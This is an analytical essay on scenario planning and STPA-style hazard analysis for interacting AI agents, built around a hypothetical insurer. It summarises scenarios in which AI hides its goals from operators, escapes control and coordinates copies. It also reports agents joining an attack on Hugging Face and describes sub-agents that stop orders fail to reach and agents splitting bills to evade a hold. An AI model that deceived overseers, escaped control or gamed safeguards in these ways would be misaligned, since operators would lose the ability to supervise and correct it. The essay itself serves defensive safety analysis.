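Planners start with a decision they want to test and list the forces that could affect it. They then pick the critical uncertainties, which are the forces that matter a lot and have outcomes that are hard to predict. They combine the possible outcomes, write a consistent story for each combination they keep, and test their plan in each one.

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to let its payment agent keep paying claims without human approval for the next five years, with the two-day hold on large payments as the main safeguard. The driving forces include the price of models, new regulation, the habits of fraudsters and the number of storms. Some forces only look uncertain. Wack called an event a predetermined element if it has already happened, or almost certainly will, but its consequences have yet to unfold. If most repairers have already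 signed contracts for agents, every scenario should include those agents. It is still uncertain how fast they will learn from refusals and whether any common rules will bind them.

| | Industry rules bind the repairers' agents | No common rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents learn little from refusals | The plan works, and the hold may be longer than necessary | The plan mostly works, but the insurer can't always tell whose agent it is dealing with |
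| The agents learn quickly | The plan works only if the rules limit resubmissions | The plan fails, because agents split large bills to stay below the hold |

The insurer learns from the exercise that its safeguard depends on nobody splitting bills. The insurer could total the bills on a claim before applying the hold, which would help a great deal if the agents learn quickly and cost little if they don't.

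Shell and the consultancy Global Business Network popularized this grid with two uncertainties. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), it has spread so widely that most practitioners don't know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. The grid is easy to read, but it leaves out everything beyond the two chosen uncertainties. Planners who want to include more uncertainties can use morphological analysis, in which they list the possible outcomes of each one, form every combination and remove those that make no sense.

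### Exploratory, normative and probabilistic scenarios

The insurer's four stories are exploratory, because they describe what could happen. A normative scenario describes a future somebody wants, and planners work backwards from it to find the steps that would lead there, a method called backcasting. A probabilistic scenario includes an estimate of its likelihood. According to Harvard Business Review, these differences are linked to where the planners worked, with the Americans stressing probability, the French what should happen, and Shell plausibility. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) also identify three schools of technique, and report that another writer called the field "methodological chaos".

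Planners who write an exploratory scenario do not claim that it will happen or say how likely it is, so later events cannot show that they were wrong, as they can with a forecaster. This frees planners to consider uncomfortable futures, but it also removes the most obvious way to tell a good set of scenarios from a bad one.

Some projects combine scenarios with probability estimates. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and FLI, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote four AI scenarios for 2030 and asked workshop participants for probabilities on related questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warn readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

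### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, has produced two editions of its AI scenarios. The first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, although the office did much of the work in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The office used input from more than 70 experts to draw up 27 sub-uncertainties, which it grouped into five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

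For each of the five, the office described two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested the outcomes against one another and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the most diverse and interesting ones. The five selected included "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which firms automate jobs and the public turns against them, and "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than many expected.

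The second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026. The office kept the method and most of the structure, but it rewrote the evidence and the stories, and it made job losses a sixth uncertainty separate from use. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
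| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models almost as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people check most of the work and the economy booms, while Transformation Economy has mass unemployment and profits that flow abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, hides its goals from the people who run it and controls critical systems.

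AI agents appear in every scenario, mostly as workers. Even where progress slows, groups of agents plan, delegate and check each other's work better than they do today. The office counts this as an advance and does not consider that agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. In Take-Off, agents coordinate and do business with one another too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise directly.

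Failures between agents get much less attention. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control because of misaligned goals, sabotage or "cascading multi-agent failures", but the office does not explain how a cascading failure would happen. Its appendix lists 28 sub-uncertainties, none of which concerns how agents affect one another. The four under security are alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use, all of which an analyst could study one AI system at a time.

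The office recommends three exercises to departments: backcasting from a future they want, stress-testing a policy in all five scenarios, and asking what an unexpected shock would do. The shock can be a policy that should work but doesn't, a trend that should continue but stops, or an event that nobody expects. The office also gives readers six prompts, such as how a team would meet its objectives in a given scenario and what it would have to monitor to know which future was approaching. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) calls these prompts recommended actions, which makes them sound more binding than they are.

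The health department has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that the question for health care is how the country uses advanced AI, not whether it will exist. It then asked clinicians, regulators and others whether the scenarios were credible and complete. These changes made the scenarios more useful for hospitals, but the department dropped both futures in which progress slows, so a plan that relies on rapid progress would pass its test.

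### A set with nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a larger set in much the same way. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

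The Centre for Future Generations says its staff reduced these to about ten by discarding every combination that contained a pair or triplet of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouping the rest by similarity. The published set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five core scenarios with two endings each. It organises them by whether AI-automated research makes progress fast and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

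The British office left any action by its own government out of its scenarios, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The think tank instead included an international agreement among its nine questions, so readers can compare futures with and without one. Another of its questions was whether economically useful agents exist, defined as agents that reliably complete common office tasks of more than five steps. That question, too, concerns what an agent can do alone, and none of the nine covers what happens when agents with different owners interact.

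### How much five stories cover

The five scenarios in the first British edition cover 5 of the 32 possible combinations, or about 16%. In the second edition, six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and scoring each uncertainty on a five-point scale allows 5⁶ = 15,625.

These ratios overstate the gap, because many of the combinations differ in ways that wouldn't matter to a given policy, and 15,625 scenarios would be too many to read. A more useful test is whether the set at least shows each important pair of outcomes together. In the first edition, both scenarios with open access scored 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with tightly held models scored 4 or 5. A department could go through the whole set without having to consider models that were open and safe, or closed and dangerous. No scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the 32 combinations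 have high cooperation.

The second edition fills some of these gaps. Take-Off combines restricted access with dangerous AI, and Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation. But still no scenario has both very open access and high security. Take-Off is the only scenario with top capability, and it also has the worst security, so a department whose policy fails there can't easily tell whether it failed because the AI is so capable or because nobody controls it.

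Five scenarios can't show every pair of extremes for five uncertainties, but six can:

| Story | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | High | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 3 | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| 5 | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
| 6 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

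For any two columns, each of the four possible pairings appears in at least one row. Some of these stories may be hard to write convincingly, and the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures like the one in the first row. Still, planners could check a draft set against a table like this in a few minutes to see which pairs they had left out.

Interacting agents are harder to cover. Suppose the market around the insurer grows to ten types of agent: the insurer's own intake, checking and payment agents, and those of repairers, customers, parts suppliers, car-hire firms, banks, reinsurers and the regulator. Ten types form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more.

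The insurer doesn't need 1,013 scenarios, because one story can include all ten types. But the writer has to work out how the types would affect one another, and a few paragraphs will cover perhaps three or four of the pairs. The outcomes in the British scenarios come from experts' judgement about broad forces such as investment and trade. An expert may judge well how cheaper models affect adoption but not know what happens when a parts supplier's pricing agent and a car-hire firm's booking agent both react to the same delay. A story will leave out any interaction its writer doesn't foresee, and more stories by the same writer may not help.

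### The plausibility filter

Both teams removed combinations that seemed implausible. This is hard to avoid, since some combinations contradict themselves and officials won't spend time on futures they find absurd. But a surprise is by definition something that people thought implausible beforehand, so a vote among experts tends to remove the futures they are least prepared for.

A single rule can eliminate many combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China unless AI could already automate much of AI research, because otherwise governments would probably not make AI a security priority. Forbidding that one pair of answers eliminated a quarter of all combinations, 128 of the 512. But in its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science writes that countries around the world increasingly treat AI as a matter of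 national security, even though it also reports that AI has so far only sped up parts of AI research. This weakens the reason for the rule, although it isn't yet the race that the think tank defined, which requires huge state projects on both sides.

The think tank also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because the peaceful futures are unlikely. A reader who sees only the finished set of scenarios could easily conclude that open models always end in disaster.

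Outside reviewers can correct some of this. The think tank's staff had assumed that an escalating race would lead to acute conflict. Its experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, and the think tank then wrote both endings. The British office has two other ways to include surprises. Its first edition lists "wildcards", or more radical outcomes, beside each uncertainty, and in the second edition's shock exercise, departments consider events that are not in any scenario. Both methods cover only events that someone involved has thought of.

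### Actors that respond to policy

Each scenario in the British set stays fixed while a department tests whether its policy would still work in it. This suits a flood defence, because the height of a wall doesn't affect the rain. It is less suitable for agents and the companies that run them, because they adjust to the policy.

Suppose a regulator tests a rule that a person must approve every insurance payment over $1,000. The rule looks manageable in Slow Burn and expensive in Transformation Economy. Neither scenario includes how the repairers' agents would respond, probably by splitting an $1,800 bill into two bills of $900. A capability score has a similar weakness because it describes the most advanced systems of the day as a whole. The insurer's losses may depend on its checkers running on last year's cheap model while the repairers have bought the best one available.

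The office can answer that it left policy out on purpose and expects departments to think through the responses. In one prompt, it asks whether a proposal would make some scenarios more likely. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves departments with the hardest part of the analysis. They can share that work in a group, as in the Canadian workshop behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures. Live exercises, such as those run by RAND, go further by assigning roles to people who can react.

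### How quickly scenarios go out of date

The first British edition appeared in April 2025, 15 months after the date on its cover. The office had warned in the text that parts might soon become dated. The Centre for Future Generations took eight months to develop its scenarios, from August 2024 to April 2025, and admits that the expected path of AI can change substantially in one or two months. During those eight months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that competed with American ones, and the staff had to revise the scenarios without another structured round of expert review.

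Even a new edition can contain old evidence. In its 2026 edition, the British office reports that the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. Its appendix, citing work from 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the rise would have taken more than four years, since it amounts to about seven and a half doublings, but it took far less. A department that planned for 2030 using the appendix figure would expect much slower change than one that relied on the main text.

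Events can also happen earlier than a scenario predicts. Open Frontier, which is set in 2030, describes agents that have escaped their operators' control and coordinate vast numbers of copies of themselves. In July 2026, the month after publication, about 700 of the agents that OpenAI was testing joined the attack on Hugging Face. The incident matches only part of the scenario, but it is evidence both for and against the method. The office had identified roughly the right kind of event, but a department that took the date literally would have thought it had years to prepare.

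The structure of a scenario set seems to last longer than its contents. When the office reviewed its 2023 uncertainties, it found that they still covered the main questions, and it made only small changes. It also scores them relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 in the 2026 edition still means AI substantially better than today's. An organisation could therefore keep its list of uncertainties for several years and rewrite the stories every few months, which is much less work than starting again.

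### Whether scenarios improve judgement

The usual evidence for scenario planning, Shell's success, is weak. It comes from a single company, with no comparison to a similar company that didn't use scenarios, and people who worked at Shell wrote much of the literature about it. Even Shell had trouble using its scenarios. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to make effective decisions with them.

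The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to work through scenarios for the future of countries they knew well and then estimate the chances of different outcomes. Considering more scenarios led them to assign more total probability, until the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, because they could find something believable in almost any story.

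The insurer's managers could make the same mistake. They might at first put the chance that organised fraud will double within three years at 20%. If they had first read three vivid accounts of how it could happen, through forged photographs, corrupt repairers or agents that learn what the checkers let through, they might have given each route 15%. If the routes can't overlap, those estimates add up to 45%, although the managers have no new evidence. Adding steps to a story can also make it more convincing while making it less likely. A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has a 17% chance of coming true (0.7⁵).

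Other experiments favour the method. Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), found that working with scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps anyone who was overconfident. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), reported that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded and improved their decisions. These were short university exercises, and they don't show that a ministry that uses scenarios makes better policy after five years.

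The findings are compatible because scenarios make people consider futures other than the one they had in mind. This helps those who were too sure of that future, but it also makes unlikely scenarios feel likely. The British office and the Centre for Future Generations were therefore sensible when they chose not to attach likelihoods to theirs. The insurer should estimate likelihoods separately, from counted cases where it has them, and preferably before anyone reads the scenarios.

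Practitioners answer most of these criticisms by arguing that scenarios train people to notice things, so a set doesn't have to cover every case. WikiEducator quotes Kees van der Heijden, who worked on scenarios at Shell, as writing that "[f]orecasting produces answers, but scenario planning had made people ask the crucial questions". On this view, a manager who has once thought about bill-splitting will recognise it early, even in a form that no scenario described.

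The reply is persuasive about coverage in general, and the experiments on overconfidence give it some support. But scenarios direct readers' attention to the subjects they cover. An official trained on the British set would learn to watch employment, open models and relations with China, but would have little prompting to ask what happens when two departments' agents share a budget. The office encourages policy teams to write their own narratives on top of its scenarios, and for interacting agents this seems necessary. A useful story for the insurer would name the agents and the owner of each, and follow a single claim from the first estimate to the payment.

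### Scenarios and risks written by language models

If writing time limits the number of stories, a language model removes that limit. It could draft a story for each of the second British edition's 64 combinations in an afternoon, but it is unclear whether its ideas would be any good.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with real ones using the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants name a technology's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and then the effects on society as a whole. The study covered four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only a concept, for arranging one's own death. In one chain of consequences, families talked to the griefbot every day, its misuse led to lawsuits, and the lawsuits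 overloaded the courts.

The team ran the simulation 30 times for each use and got 86 to 110 consequences per use, which it condensed to between 27 and 47 distinct risks. It also held sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. These 84 people named 13 to 33 risks for each use. Experts then rated 103 of the simulated participants' risks and 89 of the human ones. They judged the human experts' risks less far-reaching but more likely than the simulated ones. The laypeople's risks carried more emotion and were generally less far-reaching too.

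Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should widen the search for risks and people should judge the results. The evidence supports this division of labour, with some reservations. Their software sorted the simulated output and filtered it for society-wide risks before the experts rated it, which may account for part of the difference in reach, and different experts rated the two lists. The ratings are also opinions about risks that mostly haven't happened, so a long list of far-reaching harms could reflect foresight or just plausible invention. Seven senior specialists who reviewed 85 of the simulated participants' risks added 19 that the participants had missed.

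The study contains little directly about agents that interact, because all four uses involve one AI giving personal support to one person. The team considered AI-powered co-workers, a much closer case, but dropped the idea because it was unclear how mature the technology was. Simulated participants that share a model may also share its blind spots, as the insurer's checkers might, so 30 runs can't be counted as 30 independent opinions. A model may be especially poor at anticipating failures caused by its own habits, such as not checking what another agent is permitted to see.

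Even so, the insurer could use a model for the part of the work that human authors can't manage. The model could propose one way each of the 45 pairs of agent types might cause a loss, and staff who know the claims business could review the list. At ten minutes a pair, the review would take seven and a half hours. Reviewing all 1,013 groups at that pace would take about 169 hours, or more than four working weeks, so the staff would have to decide which larger groups are worth the time. They could begin with groups whose members share a budget, a data source or a model, since the insurer can find those in its own records without predicting anything.

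## System-theoretic hazard analysis

Once the insurer knows which agents share a budget or a data source, it still has to work out what could go wrong between them. In system-theoretic hazard analysis, the analyst starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid, then examines who is responsible for preventing each loss, what commands they can give and what information they receive.

System-theoretic hazard analysis comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her premise is that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, and that a broken part is only one possible reason. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs during the descent set off a false signal. This was normal for the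 sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

An analyst who knew about the false signal could have added it to a fault tree. But someone who starts from a list of parts and asks how each can break is unlikely to identify a part that is working normally as a cause.

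### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), calls component-level analysis insufficient and system-theoretic approaches essential, because security risks often emerge from interactions.

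The agencies give very little instruction in system-theoretic hazard analysis. Their passage on it consists of one paragraph and four bullet points, followed by two links to MIT material. The bullets name Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a version of it for security, and CAST, a related method for investigating past incidents. There is no worked example, so an insurer that wants to follow the advice has to learn STPA from another source. The passage comes in a chapter on future risks, and elsewhere the agencies still want organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They are therefore adding to conventional risk assessment, not replacing it.

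### Losses, hazards and controllers

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of controllers, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and traces why a controller might give them.

The insurer wants to avoid two losses: paying money it doesn't owe, and not paying an honest claimant what it owes. For each loss, the analyst names a hazard and negates it to get a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy.

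| Hazard | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| The amount due to leave the account is more than the insurer owes on the claim | The amount must never be more than the insurer owes |
| A valid claim is still unpaid after the deadline in the policy | The insurer must pay valid claims by the deadline |

A second kind of constraint specifies what must happen if the first kind is violated. For example, if too much money leaves the account, the insurer must notice and try to recover it.

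Leveson and Thomas advise against naming any part of the system in a hazard. "A checker misreads an invoice" describes a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other causes. They also recommend drawing the system's boundary around whatever its designers can at least partly control. For the insurer, that includes its own agents, its staff and its rules for resubmitting claims, but not the repairers' agents.

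The second step produces a diagram called the control structure, in which commands point down and feedback points up. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Command | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims managers | Set the payment limits and the length of the hold | Monthly figures on discovered fraud |
| Claims staff | Cancel a held payment | A list of held payments |
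| Three checking agents | Object to a claim | The intake agent's summary |
| Payment agent | Release payment | Objections, and the amount on the claim file |

Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. In the lander's software, this model wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground. The payment agent builds its model of a claim only from the file and any objections.

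Sometimes the table alone reveals a weakness. For example, the managers set the limits using figures on discovered fraud, so if a new kind of fraud went undetected, those figures would look normal to them.

### Unsafe ways to release a payment

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. For "release payment", they might look like this:

| Type | Unsafe command |
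| --- | --- |
| Not given | The agent does not pay a valid claim that every checker passed |
| Wrongly given | The agent pays a bill that another of the insurer's agents has already settled |
| Mistimed | The agent pays after the repairer has changed the estimate that the checkers passed |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps paying the daily rate for a hire car after the repair has ended |

The last type applies only to commands that continue over time, such as applying a brake or paying a daily rate. Carlucci and colleagues found no examples of it among the seven commands they analysed at an AI developer.

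The earlier fault tree missed the hazard of a mistimed payment. Suppose a repairer's agent submits an $800 estimate and all three checkers correctly pass it. The insurer lets repairers revise their estimates because they often find more damage once they start work. Before the payment goes out, the repairer's agent raises the estimate to $1,400 without good reason. The payment agent sees no objection and pays the amount on file.

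In the fault tree, both routes to a bad payment began with a bad claim. In this case, the claim was good when the checkers saw it, none of them made a mistake, and the intake agent left nothing out. If this happened to 1 in 10,000 of the insurer's 990,000 good claims, it would cause 99 bad payments a year, compared with about 11 from the tree's two routes combined. The two-day hold could make the problem worse for large payments, because it gives the repairer's agent more time to change the estimate.

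### From causes to constraints

For the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues used a procedure by John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, which has four questions about where a control loop can go wrong. Applied to the changed estimate, they produce four different causes:

1. The controller has correct information but still gives an unsafe command. The payment agent can see that the estimate changed, but it has no instruction to send the claim back.
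2. The information is wrong or late. The file shows "no objections" next to the claim number and does not record which version the checkers saw.
3. The command is correct but does not get through. Staff cancel the payment, but the payment agent has already sent that day's batch to the bank.
4. The command arrives but does not have the intended effect. The bank receives the cancellation but cannot reverse a completed transfer.

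The analyst can then write a more specific constraint, such as "the checkers' clearance lapses whenever the claim changes". This also covers changes that nobody has thought of, such as a new bank account or a different car. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues more generally that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but they can prevent whole classes of them.

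A HAZOP team might have found the same problem by using the guide word "late", and the insurer can now add it to the fault tree. STPA's advantage is that the analyst has to consider every command in every relevant situation, including those in which all the agents follow their instructions.

### Responsibilities missing from the plan

An organisation can begin the analysis before it has built anything. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in an MIT thesis in 2015, applies the same ideas to a document describing how a planned system should operate. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another. If the insurer's plan calls only for a "regular review" of the threshold above which payments wait two days, the analyst would note that it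 does not specify who the reviewer is or what information the reviewer will get.

Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) tried STECA on AI companies' internal use of coding agents. No company publishes a document suitable for the analysis, so they wrote one for a generic developer, drawing on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and legislation. They had no operational data, and their findings describe only the public record, not any company's actual practice.

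They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a model with 21 control relationships. Four tasks had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the AI if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

A company may well have assigned these jobs internally without saying so publicly. But California law requires the risk assessment and the summaries, so Carlucci and colleagues think outsiders should be able to verify who does them. Public documents also describe tools that enforce rules, such as a list of commands agents may run, without naming who writes the rules. A reviewer who approves each exception separately could miss how far the rules have loosened overall.

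Another of their findings is too broad. They report that the public record names someone who can expand an AI's deployment but nobody who can reduce it, although in their own table the executive safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The record does lack a named person who can pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

### Valid commands that arrive too late

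Carlucci and colleagues then applied STPA to a simplified company with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent. One unsafe command was the safety team's order to shut down the agent, given only after the agent had produced something harmful. The order is correct and the team has the authority to give it, but it may come too late because the warning sat in a queue or because the company's procedure requires several people to agree first.

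According to the public sources used in the analysis, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's interaction ends. Some agents work for hours or a whole day at a time. If the 30 minutes start only when an eight-hour run ends, a reviewer might not see a harmful action from the first minute until more than eight hours later.

A million claims a year is about 57 every half hour, so if the payment agent began paying every claim to the wrong account, about 57 payments would go out before anyone could react to an alarm delayed by 30 minutes. The insurer could shorten the delay or slow down the payments. Carlucci and colleagues' constraints allow both, since they require the company to throttle the agent or hold back its output whenever oversight can't keep up.

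### Ordinary variation that adds up

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with systems that deteriorate even though every control seems to work. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, its preconditions, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its time limits. When one function's output feeds into another, the analyst considers what happens if both vary within their normal range at the same time.

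Suppose the insurer tolerates a miss rate of up to 10% from each checker. After complaints about slow payments, staff make all three slightly more lenient, and each one's miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, still within its limit. But even if their misses stay independent, expected bad payments rise from 1.25 to about 5.1 a year (10,000 × 0.08³). FRAM directs the analyst to the shared pressure behind the three changes, though it does not include this calculation.

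Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns in their generic developer:

- Several safeguards loosen together under the same pressure to work faster. Exceptions accumulate, for instance, and staff delete alarms that never caught anything.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code and tests, which then become the standard for judging the agents' later work.
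- A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code, and checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

The last pattern could easily occur at the insurer if staff read a checker's reasoning before looking at a held claim.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has shown that they occur. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues relied only on published descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

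Leveson and Hollnagel, who created the two methods, disagree about how safety engineering is practiced today. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that Hollnagel's account of it has "very little or no resemblance" to what engineers do. An insurer can use both methods without settling this dispute, because it can check each finding against its own records.

### Comparisons with older methods

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA, event trees or HAZOP, STPA found all the causes that the older method found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified its cause. However, the handbook gives no details of these comparisons and refers readers to workshop presentations. Leveson and Thomas also developed the method and teach it.

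According to a presentation by HyungJun Kim, Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, along with additional design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. In a review of methods for nuclear control systems, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, Ossi Teikari also reports that STPA has found faults that older methods missed in some systems.

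In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) show that STPA can miss hazards that FMEA finds. They applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Their diagram shows 13 hazards that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. (Their detailed table has 11 hazards in the STPA-only group, because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.) They concluded that the methods gave similar results overall. However, STPA found more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found involved interactions between components.

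This comparison covered one fairly simple system, and its results depend on how the researchers matched the hazards. Still, a single counterexample refutes "all", and an insurer that replaced FMEA with STPA might miss some hazards that FMEA would have found. None of these comparisons involved AI agents that adapt to one another, so the case for using STPA on such systems rests mostly on the method's logic.

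The evidence on cost is also mixed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which favours STPA, describes such methods as labour-intensive and identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 ways things could go wrong with seven commands, then had another instance of the model group them into 35 types. This saves time, but they warn that it can skew which scenarios people consider. Language-model tools for hazard analysis can also create hazards themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool, and the hazards it lists include a report being emailed with unresolved errors.

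### Differences between analysts

Two competent teams could draw the insurer's controllers differently. One might treat the three checkers as a single controller and so never consider that they could disagree. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which let others inspect an analyst's judgements but still depend on them.

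*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives scenarios a fixed structure, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. This helps with scenario building, the last step of STPA, but it can't make up for a controller that the analyst left out of the control structure diagram.

The insurer could instead have two teams work separately and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many hazards both missed. In the car study, STPA found 13 of FMEA's 21 hazards, or about 62%. If the 22 hazards STPA found were also 62% of all hazards, the total would be about 36, and the combined list of 30 would be missing about 6. The number missing is probably higher, because hazards that are easy to find with one method tend to be easy to find with the other.

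STPA depends on the analyst, so the insurer shouldn't treat a finished STPA table as proof that it has found every hazard. Fault trees also depend on the analyst, so this is no reason to prefer them.

### Results without likelihoods

STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Leveson and Thomas let analysts rank results by the seriousness of the losses they could lead to, but equally serious losses would get the same rank however often they occurred. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA, unlike FMEA, has no step for setting priorities. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because numbers based only on public documents would look better founded than they were.

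Leveson and Thomas avoid probabilities because failure rates make sense for parts that fail at random, and they argue that software and people do not. The argument is weaker for language models, whose output varies at random. The insurer can run the same claim through a checker 1,000 times and count the misses, though the count may no longer apply once the model or the claims change.

A board with a limited budget still has to choose what to fix first. The insurer could use STPA to find routes to a loss, then add those routes to its fault tree and measure the ones it can count. For example, it should be able to count from its own records how many estimates changed after the checks and before payment. For a scenario it can't count, it can at least compare the size of the loss with the cost of the constraint. Making a clearance expire when a claim changes is cheap enough to justify without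 a probability.

### Agents that change the diagram

The control structure shows the connections that exist when the analyst draws it, but agents can add new ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), the Canadian edition of the Five Eyes guidance, notes that some systems can create sub-agents on their own. The payment agent might start ten copies of itself on a busy day, and an order from staff to stop it might reach only the original.

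A careful analyst could anticipate that case. Leveson and Thomas stress that commands shown in the diagram may not be obeyed, and Carlucci and colleagues' list of causes includes processes that keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. An analyst who can't predict which connections will appear can still write a constraint that covers all of them, such as "no agent may start another without registering it", and ask who would notice a violation.

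Before the attack on Hugging Face, STPA could have led an analyst to ask what would happen if the agents' isolation failed, and who would find out. It would not have predicted the message board or how the agents would use it. Each new type of connection therefore makes part of the analysis out of date, and the insurer needs a record of actual traffic between its agents to compare with the diagram.

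### When nobody controls the whole system

STPA works best when a single organisation sets the rules. The insurer can diagram its own five agents, assign each safety task and change the design. If it formed a federation with a few large repair chains, they could draw a joint diagram, but each company would have to disclose how its agents make decisions. Some chains would probably refuse, since that information would help the insurer negotiate lower prices.

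In an open environment, thousands of repairers, suppliers and customers might use agents that answer to no common authority. The insurer can still analyse its own side, because STPA defines a hazard by what could happen under the worst outside conditions. It can design its payment rules on the assumption that any repairer's agent will try to exploit them. This protects the insurer from the other parties, but it does not cover harm that arises among them. If the pricing agents of several parts suppliers react to one another and drive up the cost of every repair, the cause lies outside the insurer's diagram and may not be in any other party's diagram either.

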